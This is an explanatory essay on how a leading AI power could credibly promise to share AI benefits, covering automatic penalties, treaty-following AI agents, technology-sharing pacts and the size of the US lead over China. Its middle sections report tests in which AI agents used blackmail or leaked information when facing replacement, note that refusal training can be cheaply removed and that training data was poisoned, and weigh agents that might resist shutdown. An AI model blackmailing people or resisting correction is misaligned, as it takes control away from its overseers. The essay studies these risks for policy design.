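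The times are guesses based on past projects. An American research consortium began work on ASML's current printing technology in 1997, and chipmakers first used it for mass production around 2019. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips.

If foreign suppliers stopped deliveries, the United States would keep the chips it had but could not add many more, which would badly hurt a fast-growing leader. Suppose the leader's computing capacity and AI revenue double every year, it has promised 10 percent of that revenue, and a cutoff stops all growth until it can replace the suppliers. By the formula for losing data centers abroad, a 10 percent loss equals a delay of 1.8 months. If replacing the suppliers took longer than that, the leader would eventually lose more revenue than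 it saved by defaulting.

Unlike a fixed deposit, this penalty grows with the leader's economy, because the suppliers can withhold the leader's future growth. But the penalty weakens when growth slows. If revenue doubled only every ten years, default would save the United States more than it cost unless the resulting delay exceeded 18 months.

AI could also shorten the delay. Suppose that replacing ASML takes six years of research and four years of building and testing. If AI makes the research ten times faster and the building and testing twice as fast, the total falls from ten years to 2.6. Most of what remains is physical work, so speeding up the research further would hardly help. But the United States could start this work before it defaulted. With a head start of two and a half years, it would face a delay of about five weeks and would gain from defaulting.

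The partners would probably notice such a large project but might not know what it was for. The United States already subsidizes domestic chip factories, partly because it fears a Chinese attack on Taiwan. An agreement could allow these subsidies and require the United States to deposit more with a third party as it became less dependent.

Suppliers would also have to be willing to risk using their leverage. ASML's machines contain light sources from an American subsidiary, so the United States could retaliate against the Netherlands. Taiwan relies on American military protection, much as Britain did when it gave up its uranium. China is less constrained. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports during a trade dispute, which helped bring about a truce with the United States. But a rival can also withhold materials for reasons unrelated to benefit sharing.

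### Penalties that nobody has to impose

Since suppliers may hesitate, the leader could install a penalty that takes effect without them. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. The mechanism would lock or destroy some of the leader's AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure if there were evidence that the leader had broken its promise. The trigger they have in mind is a military first strike, but it could also be a missed payment.

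For example, a custodian could send a signed receipt each day the United States was up to date with its payments. If a receipt failed to arrive, a fifth of American AI chips would lock for 30 days. This would happen without a vote, whereas the countries in a shared-key arrangement would each have to decide whether to block a license.

A rival could trigger the penalty by blocking a receipt. The chips could instead lock only when they receive a signed notice of default. A rival would then have to forge a notice to trigger the penalty, but the United States could escape it by blocking a real one. Patell and Guest think that blocking a signal may often be easier than forging one, though the reverse may be true of physical sensors such as radar.

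Accidents could also trigger the penalty. If one receipt in a thousand fails to arrive, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 31 percent. Requiring three failures in a row would nearly eliminate the problem if failures were independent, but a damaged cable could block receipts for a week. Temporarily locking the chips would make a false alarm less harmful than destroying them would, but it would also weaken the penalty for default. An override would also help, but Patell and Guest note that it might let a dominant state escape punishment.

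The United States could still escape by building new systems without the lock, so Patell and Guest tentatively suggest that detecting such systems could trigger the penalty. The penalty would then cover preparations for escape, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty covered radars. But a data center is much easier to hide than a radar the size of a large building.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that their owner could use only for defense. A simple version is a missile that disables itself when it enters a certain country. If that country held the leader's deposit, the leader would find it harder to take the deposit back by force. The missile would only need to detect its own location, which is easier than determining who attacked first. But partners would have to check that the leader had not kept other weapons without this restriction.

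### The snapback on Iran

The closest precedent for an automatic penalty is the snapback in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to stop them. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not keep the sanctions from returning.

The first attempt to use the snapback failed. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In 2020 it tried to restore the UN sanctions too, but most of the Council held that the United States was no longer a participant and refused to recognize the attempt.

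Britain, France and Germany succeeded in restoring the sanctions on Iran in 2025. They notified the Council on 28 August that Iran was violating the deal. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the decision failed a week later. The sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China called the move invalid and said they would not be bound by it.

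The snapback didn't stop Iran from starting to exceed the deal's nuclear limits in 2019, after the United States had left. The Europeans triggered it only in 2025, weeks before it was due to expire that October. An expiry date can force partners to choose between punishing a breach and losing the power to punish it.

The penalty was also one-sided. The United States faced no automatic penalty when it abandoned the deal, and Iran's main remedy was to stop complying itself. A benefit-sharing agreement would need a penalty aimed at its strongest member, and that member would have the most influence over the drafting.

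### Acting before the leader is safe

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage can, by definition, prevent others from retaliating effectively, and it can't restore their leverage with another promise. If a dominant United States gave China a switch that disabled American data centers, it could also take the switch away or build data centers that the switch didn't control. The United States would remain vulnerable only as long as it wanted to. The leader's partners therefore have to preserve that vulnerability while they can still respond to an attempt to remove it.

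Forethought suggests that two powers could each keep a way to disable the other's capabilities as those capabilities grow, so that either would need a much larger lead before it could safely break the bargain. It also warns that this balance may be too fragile to last.

If the partners wait for a missed payment before responding, they may be too late. Suppose that defaulting would save the United States 100, and that the partners could impose a penalty costing it 200. The threat deters default only while they have more than a 50 percent chance of carrying it out. If that chance falls from 90 percent to 70, then 50, then 30 as American defenses improve, a calculating leader will keep paying until it drops below half. The partners would have to respond at 70 percent, before the United States had missed a payment.

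They would find that hard to justify, and the United States would say it was only protecting itself from terrorists, as it did in 2001. The agreement would therefore have to list the forbidden preparations in advance, in terms as concrete as the location of a radar, and count each one as a breach even if every payment had arrived on time.

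## AI systems built to keep the promise

The devices so far restrain the leader from outside, so it can look for ways around them. The leader, again the United States, could instead build its promise into the AI systems that make it powerful. By then, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, might do much of its work. If those agents refused to help break the agreement, or made the payments themselves, a president who wanted to default would have to manage without them. That would get harder as the country relied on AI for more of its work, whereas a fixed deposit matters less as the country grows. A new president would inherit the same agents, which would help with the type shift problem.

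Ordinary AI agents would probably make default easier. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) point out in *Treaty-Following AI* that human officials may refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press, and that they risk sanctions and prosecution if they obey. An AI agent has no career to protect. The paper also cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. If obedient agents replaced the staff of the US Treasury, there might be nobody left to object to a secret default.

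### Writing the terms into a specification

The simplest approach uses a model specification, the document in which a developer describes how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to American specifications. A developer could also add sharing terms, for example by telling its models not to help anyone hide revenue that partners have a claim on.

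Patell and Guest think such a clause would send a signal even if Americans could easily get around it. The government could strengthen the signal by changing specifications only through a public process, auditing any removal of a guarantee, and limiting access to models without the guarantee. But the United States would still control both the specifications and the models, and training doesn't always make a model follow its specification.

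### Treaty-following AI

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose agents that loyally follow their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Their proposal extends the idea of law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call a plausibly desirable form of AI in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Unlike a company's specification, the treaty would be a text that several governments had agreed on. Maas and Olasunkanmi think their proposal could make promises to share AI's benefits nearly irrevocable.

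Suppose an American company asks its agent to move $400 billion of AI revenue into a new subsidiary. The agent looks for treaty provisions that might apply, works out the plausible readings, and checks any rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It then estimates the chance that the transfer would breach the treaty. If the treaty sets the acceptable risk at 10 percent and the estimate is 80 percent, the agent refuses and suggests a legal alternative.

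AI can already do some of this legal work. In a 2025 experiment that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in an international law competition for students. The arguments received average to superior scores, though the judges found their substantive analysis weak. In another experiment, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of international law but did not use it to reach their own answers. Models have improved a great deal since, so these tests may understate what they can do now.

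More skilled agents could still be biased. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and a government may prefer agents that choose the most favorable reading it could defend. If AI revenue could plausibly be $1.6 trillion or $2 trillion, and the United States owes 10 percent, the lower figure saves it $40 billion a year. The partners could also try to influence the agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, which published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to get them into AI training data. In tests, leading chatbots then repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. A partner could similarly flood the internet with its own interpretation of the treaty, so the agents should rely only on authenticated records.

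### One annual payment

Such a treaty would define AI revenue, and a tribunal would settle disputes about the definition. AI agents can read very long documents, so the definition could run to thousands of pages and cover cases such as a company that uses its best AI itself instead of selling access. In one year, for example, the US Treasury's AI agents might count $1.6 trillion of undisputed revenue, while a company argues that another $400 billion came from robots and doesn't count. If the partners' share is 10%, the agents would pay them $160 billion and send $40 billion to a custodian until the tribunal decides.

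The agents could miss a breach if they divided the work. One might transfer the robot contracts to a new firm, another might close the old accounts, and a third might correctly add up the remaining revenue. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent may consider its own step legal even when the combined result is not. At least one agent would therefore have to check the whole transaction.

Somebody also has to authorize the payment. Maas and Olasunkanmi define their agents by what they refuse to do, but a leader can default by doing nothing. If the Treasury secretary has to sign for the $160 billion, she can decline to sign without asking any agent to break the treaty. Congress could instead authorize the payments permanently, as it does for interest on the national debt, and give an agent control of the account. Or the treaty could forbid agents to work for large AI companies while a payment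 was overdue. That would hurt the United States much more, but it would also hurt the companies' customers.

Suppose the president orders the agent to cancel the payment. The agent refuses and notifies the tribunal. The president can still switch it off or tell the bank to ignore it. An agent that resisted being switched off could be far more dangerous than a missed payment, so it would be safer to let the United States stop the agent and have the custodian treat this as a default. The United States could then still avoid paying, but it could not hide the default.

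Forethought discusses harsher versions, in which each side could give AI systems the power to retaliate against the other's breaches, or to damage its own side if it broke the deal. Forethought compares the first idea to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, but thinks AI could make the response proportionate to the breach. It also warns that the other side might struggle to verify what such a system would do.

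By the following year, the United States may have replaced the agent with a newer model. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that people could store copies of the original model in several places and reload it to check whether later models had kept its goals. But the original might be much less capable than the models it was checking.

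Small chances of failure would also add up. With two new generations a year, the duty has to be handed over 20 times in a decade. If each handover works 95 percent of the time, the chance that all 20 work is only 36 percent. That chance rises to 82 percent if each handover is 99 percent reliable, and to 98 percent if each is 99.9 percent reliable.

Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that governments would give a model enough access and authority to police its successors, and warn that doing so would be dangerous if the model had goals of its own. They suggest that governments could instead lock certified models against changes. That might work for the payment agent, since calculating 10 percent of revenue doesn't require the newest AI. It would not work for the models that earn the revenue, because the United States would want to keep improving them.

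### Obedience and hidden copies

Partners could rely on such agents only if the agents almost never accepted forbidden requests. The United States could privately try 10,000 differently worded requests on its own model. Even if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of working, independent of the others, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would succeed.

Developers can't yet make models that reliable. In February 2026, Patell and Guest wrote that getting AI to reliably refuse certain requests was an unsolved technical problem. Users have often got models to do things their developers didn't want.

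Models may also break rules without anyone tricking them. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which a range of leading AI agents resorted to harmful behavior, such as blackmail or leaking sensitive information, when they faced replacement by a newer version or when a shift in their company's direction changed their assigned goal. They often did so despite direct orders not to.

Such tests are a poor guide to how often a Treasury agent would cheat. But the Treasury would regularly replace its agents with newer models, and a new president might want to change their goals, so the agents would face situations like those in the tests. If an agent's task were to save the government money, and it put that task above its orders, it might also underpay the partners without anyone telling it to.

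Even if a model passed every test, partners would need proof that the United States was using that model. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the deployed weights with one taken during the tests. They would also have to check the agent's instructions and tools, which affect its behavior. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest connecting every agent to a certified server that compares random samples of the agent's legal judgments with those of an independent AI.

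None of these checks would work on an unrestricted copy. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The United States could show inspectors a treaty-following model and run an altered copy in a hidden data center, which inspectors would have to find by the methods described earlier. It could also give the forbidden work to a department or private company whose agents the treaty didn't cover, so a treaty that covered only the Treasury's agents would be nearly useless.

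How much a hidden, unrestricted copy helps depends on what the other agents refuse to do. A few such copies could work out how to avoid a payment, but they could not replace millions of agents that stopped working for AI companies when the payment was late, unless the United States had secretly built enough computing capacity to run the replacements.

### A jointly built enforcer

The two sides could also build an enforcer together, so that neither had to trust the other's agents. In Forethought's example, the United States and China create an impartial military strong enough to deter either country from breaking a deal. AI systems that must enforce the deal's terms control this military. No one has managed to build such a world police force, partly because whoever captured it would control everyone else. Forethought thinks AI could reduce that danger, since jointly designed systems could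 in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That seems optimistic as long as developers can't reliably control how their models behave.

The leader could outgrow the enforcer, just as it could outgrow a fixed deposit. To prevent this, the agreement would have to give the enforcer regular upgrades to its AI and a fixed share of all new chips, but the leader could try to withhold both. An enforcer with a smaller role might only hold the deposit and decide when to pay it out. It would need much less power, though it would still need protection from the leader.

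Weapons that can't start a war, such as the self-disabling missiles described earlier, might provide some of that protection. In 1987, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their offensive use. A more ambitious weapon than the self-disabling missile would fire only after detecting an attack. Patell and Guest explain that such weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal.

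The sensors would also have to resist deception from both sides. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its missiles, while an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Negotiators might argue for a test that their own side secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think the shields could still be useful without a perfect guarantee, as long as a first strike would probably fail and a defensive one would probably succeed. But the shields would not make the United States pay what it owes.

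### Fixing mistakes without breaking the promise

A promise that the leader can't remove from its AI may also be impossible to correct. If the agents came to treat every sale by a company that uses AI as AI revenue, the United States might owe 10 percent of almost its entire economy, and its own agents would refuse to help change the rule. Patell and Guest point out that researchers often regard the ability to change an AI's goals as necessary for preventing accidents. Designing a chain of models to preserve one duty would mean partly giving up that ability.

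The duty could also last far longer than anyone intended. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would let people preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing information. With enough investment, people could build institutions that faithfully pursued those goals until outsiders stopped them or the goals required them to stop. Such institutions would benefit a partner waiting for its payments. But Patell and Guest warn that people could use the same technology to entrench badly chosen or malicious principles, which makes the usual worry about early agreements more serious.

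It is uncertain whether AI could be this faithful. If a system's values are spread across everything it has learned, as people's seem to be, new experience may change them. The duty might then fade or gradually turn into something else.

The agents' goals could include an expiry date, so that they followed the terms for 20 years, for example, and then stopped. But a leader that expected to be dominant by then would only have to wait. The terms could instead remain in force until the United States and its partners jointly approved new ones. Maas and Olasunkanmi's tribunal could deal with smaller problems by changing its interpretation over time, though governments might withdraw if it strayed too far from what they had agreed.

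If both sides must approve every change, the partners could block repairs and demand more money while a faulty system kept running. The agreement could therefore let either side stop the system immediately but require both to approve any change to the terms. While the system was off, the custodian would make the payments from the American deposit. The deposit would have to be large enough to last through the negotiations. Otherwise, the United States could escape its promise by stopping the system and refusing every repair.

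## How much of its lead the leader would have to give up

A leader with a long lead has more to share, but its promise to share is harder to believe because a rival that has fallen far behind can't punish a breach. The United States, again the leader here, could make its promise more credible by staying closer to China, its rival. If China could resume racing with a real chance of winning, the United States would have a reason to keep its word that didn't depend on a court, a custodian or a lock. But it would have to give up some of the advantage that makes it powerful.

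### Why sharing technology can work when payments fail

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which new technology benefits whoever develops it but endangers everyone. They find that the leader and the laggard can sometimes avoid the race with a self-enforcing pact, in which the laggard stops pursuing one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees a similar bargain, in which countries that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

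Money often works less well. If the United States pays China a lump sum, China can keep it and go on racing. Monthly payments avoid that problem, but China falls further behind while it isn't racing. Suppose it starts six months behind, loses another month of ground every month, and has no chance of winning once it is 24 months behind. After 18 months the United States could safely stop paying. China would foresee this and resume racing a little earlier, so the United States would stop paying earlier still, and this reasoning could repeat until there was no deal even in the first month. Payments might last if neither side could predict when China would lose its chance of winning.

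With technology sharing, the United States gives China an older discovery each time it makes a new one. China stays six months behind without doing the forbidden research, so its threat to resume racing is as strong in month 30 as in month 1. Stafford and Trager point out that such a pact can therefore work even when the leader can't credibly promise to pay. It also doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

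China's threat to resume the race works only until the United States has AI that makes it dominant, because China can't win by racing after that. A technology-sharing pact can deliver benefits until then, but any payments due afterward need other backing, such as a deposit that the United States makes while the threat still works.

### Too close or too far apart

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. To see why, suppose that winning is worth 100. In a race, accidents reduce the United States' payoff by 10, while China gains a net 5 from its research even if it loses. Under a pact, the United States is sure to win but gives up 15 by sharing its discoveries, and China receives technology worth 25.

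| China's lag | China's chance of winning a race | China's gain: race / pact | American gain: race / pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 45 / 25 | 50 / 85 | China races |
| 9 months | 15% | 20 / 25 | 75 / 85 | Both accept the pact |
| 24 months | 2% | 7 / 25 | 88 / 85 | The United States won't share, so China races |

If the US lead is three months, China would rather race than accept the pact. If the lead is 24 months, the United States has too little to fear from China to share anything. But if the United States lost 20 from a race instead of 10, it would accept the pact even with a 24-month lead.

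In this example, a leader that is 24 months ahead gets 88 from a race and 85 from a pact, so it would narrow its lead only in exchange for something else it needed, such as chips. A leader that is nine months ahead only has to share enough to stop the gap from growing. If it shared too much, China might move up to the first row and decide to race after all.

### Time to respond to cheating

The United States must also be able to respond if China secretly breaks its side of the bargain, and a shorter lead gives it less time to do so. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower. In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Most of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less left to copy.

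A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between equally capable countries can hold only if a cheater would need a long head start to gain a decisive advantage.

The time to respond also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips. In the main example, it falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. With the costs Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. Even if the follower cheated from the first day, the leader could reach the highest level of AI in the model first.

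The exact dates therefore mean little, but the conflict is real, because a longer American lead makes China's promise to hold back easier to enforce and the American promise to share harder to enforce. Better monitoring makes both promises easier to enforce.

### What the United States would concede

Even an enforceable deal has to leave both sides better off than racing. In Forethought's example from earlier, the winner of a race for dominance gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Because both countries care about proportional gains, the value of *r* units is log₁₀(*r*), which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser.

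If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, the race is worth 4*p* to it on average, the same as a guaranteed *10^(4p)* units. It will therefore concede at most

*10,000 − 10^(4p).*

The table also shows what it would concede if it cared only about the average number of units.

| American chance of winning | Most it would concede | Most it would concede if it cared only about the average | Least China would accept |
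|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,900 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 80% | 8,400 | 2,000 | 6 |
| 90% | 6,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 3,700 | 500 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 880 | 100 | 1.1 |

The last column, which assumes that China cares about proportional gains, is hard to believe. At 90 percent, China would settle for 2.5 units even though it has 10 today, because it expects to lose almost everything in a race. A real government would probably dispute the odds or refuse out of pride.

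Forethought also shows that delay reduces the joint gain from a deal on average. Suppose the American chance of winning is 80 percent today and will be either 70 or 90 percent next year, with equal probability. A deal today creates a joint gain of about 8,400 units. A deal next year would create about 9,350 units if the chance fell to 70 percent and 6,000 if it rose to 90, for an average of less than 7,700. The United States might still want to wait, since its fallback improves on average from about 1,600 units to 2,300, but China could offer it better terms to settle now.

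These figures are what the United States would agree to give up while it still fears losing. Once it has won, it will give up only what others can force it to. If China could still destroy 30 percent of the 10,000 units, the United States would give up at most 3,000, even if it had sincerely promised 6,000. If the United States had a 99 percent chance of winning, it would agree to give up at most 880, even though China could hold it to 3,000.

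Narrowing the lead raises both limits, because the United States becomes more afraid of losing and China keeps more power to retaliate. If the United States became fully dominant, China couldn't destroy anything, so the enforceable amount would be zero no matter what the two countries had agreed.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a similar choice in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

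Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out inspection and control afterward.

Each side's proposal would have made the other take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up an independent bomb program while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

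*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On this view, the American lead in 1946 was too large for a deal. But the Soviet Union was only about three years from a bomb, so it may also have been too close to having one to accept second place.

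Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from the period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". China should therefore not take an American offer to share control as proof that the United States expects to share it.

Smaller steps could ease the dispute over who goes first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a staged path from today's world to a full halt. The United States could open one data center to inspectors, transfer some technology once China opened one of its own, and continue in this way. The last step would still be difficult, because a leader that destroys its bombs or deletes its models will still know how to make them.

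### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023. The gap has varied between 4 and 14 months. Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall between 3 and 9 months.

Estimates of the lead differ partly because different people ran the tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The US government's testing center, CAISI, found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. The estimates also depend on which subjects are tested. The Decoder reports that V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning and cybersecurity.

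The estimates also depend on when models are released. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September. It fell because other companies had released newer models.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The Next Web (2026) reports a similar figure from Stanford's annual AI report, based on a leaderboard where the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. On the usual scale for such scores, people comparing two answers would prefer the American model's about 56 percent of the time. A 3 percent gap in scores doesn't mean the Chinese model is 3 percent less capable, and nobody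 can convert the gap directly into months.

The lead also depends on how well American companies protect their technology. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Epoch's estimate that a recent Chinese model trails an American one by six to seven months. It suggests the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightens its chip rules and companies make it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes the argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

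Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the time the laggard needs to reach the leader's current level. China's ability to punish a breach depends on that catch-up time, which is a forecast. In Gan's main example, it is twice the lead. Comparisons of released models also leave out any lead that companies have in unreleased ones.

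### What a narrower lead would cost

A lead gives the United States time to be careful. If it is seven months ahead and gives up four, it can delay a dangerous model for only about three months before China catches up.

The leader keeps much more of its lead if both countries pause. Gan starts with a scenario where a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and to 27 percent if both countries pause. The leader can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but a 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7 percent. This assumes the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until both have finished, the risk is 79 percent, so even a long pause would achieve almost nothing.

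A closer race may also be more reckless. In a model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states that learn they are close in ability drastically reduce safety to win, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. Dennis and colleagues suggest that benefit sharing could help by making losing the race seem less bad. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, winning brings an extra 100. If the loser is guaranteed 40 of the 100, the winner keeps 60, so winning brings only an extra 20. But China has to believe the guarantee. If the United States narrowed its lead before the guarantee was credible, the race would be closer and winning would still seem to bring the full extra 100.

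Countries outside the deal could also gain, depending on how the United States narrowed its lead over China. Suppose another country is 12 months behind the United States. If the United States slowed down by four months, that country would be eight months behind without having promised anything. If the United States instead privately gave China technology worth four months of progress, the other country would still be 12 months behind, unless the technology leaked. Publishing the technology would help every competitor, including those that had refused to cooperate.

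Sharing some technology would hardly reduce the lead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons, because an unauthorized explosion would have endangered both countries. The United States could share AI safety methods with China for the same reason, but they would do little to help China catch up, so they would not strengthen its threat to resume racing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that a state asked to give up its own advanced AI program may want a share of power, including technology or control rights, as well as benefits.

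### The 2026 debate about slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI. He argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead, so democracies should keep that lead as large as possible.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply "the larger, the better". Qian thinks much of the problem is psychological, because people keep finding new reasons to believe that China is catching up even though tests consistently show it behind. If that is right, the United States may never reach a lead it feels able to reduce.

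Amodei's approach also makes a promise to share benefits less credible while the lead is growing. But slowing down later uses up the lead, which can serve both safety and credibility. If the United States planned to spend four months on safety anyway, it could ask China for inspections or restraint in return, and the same four months would make its AI safer and its promise more believable.

A leader that slows down alone at the wrong time could increase the overall risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a cap on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the cap raises the combined chance from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader mainly near the end, which lets the less careful follower catch up just as AI becomes most dangerous. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better in the model.

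The United States might also lose less by slowing down than these arguments imply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warns against provoking a race that everyone could lose. President Trump takes the opposite view, insisting that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### What determines the sacrifice

If the United States relies on China's threat to resume racing, the sacrifice depends mainly on three lengths of time. After breaking its promise, the United States needs some time to become so dominant that China can no longer hurt it (the breakout time). Inspectors need time to detect and confirm the breach. China then needs time to catch up far enough to retaliate. The threat works only if detection and catching up together take no longer than the breakout, so

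*reduction needed in catch-up time = catch-up time − (breakout time − detection time).*

If the answer is negative, the United States doesn't have to give up anything. The table uses the earlier example in which China needs 18 months to resume training and catch up.

| Breakout time | Reduction needed if detection takes 3 months | If detection takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | None | None |
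| 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 13 months |

If a breakout takes less time than detecting it, even an equal rival can't respond in time. People who doubt that AI could bring such dominance would expect a breakout to take very long, so they would see little need for the leader to give up any of its lead.

These figures are months of catch-up time, which is different from the lead. The United States could reduce China's catch-up time by sharing technology, slowing down, or letting China keep idle data centers and trained engineers ready. The last option would give up less of the current lead but would make it easier for China to cheat.

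How much of its lead the leader must give up also depends on how much of the promise has other backing. If the United States owes 100 and has already deposited 80 where it can't take it back, a resumed race has to leave it only another 20 worse off. How much of its lead it will agree to give up depends on its chance of winning a race, how much it fears losing, and how many outsiders would benefit from a narrower lead.

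A partner without an AI program, such as Kenya, could not respond to a broken promise by resuming the AI race. A narrow gap between the United States and China would protect Kenya's share only if China were willing to risk its own benefits to enforce the American promise to Kenya.
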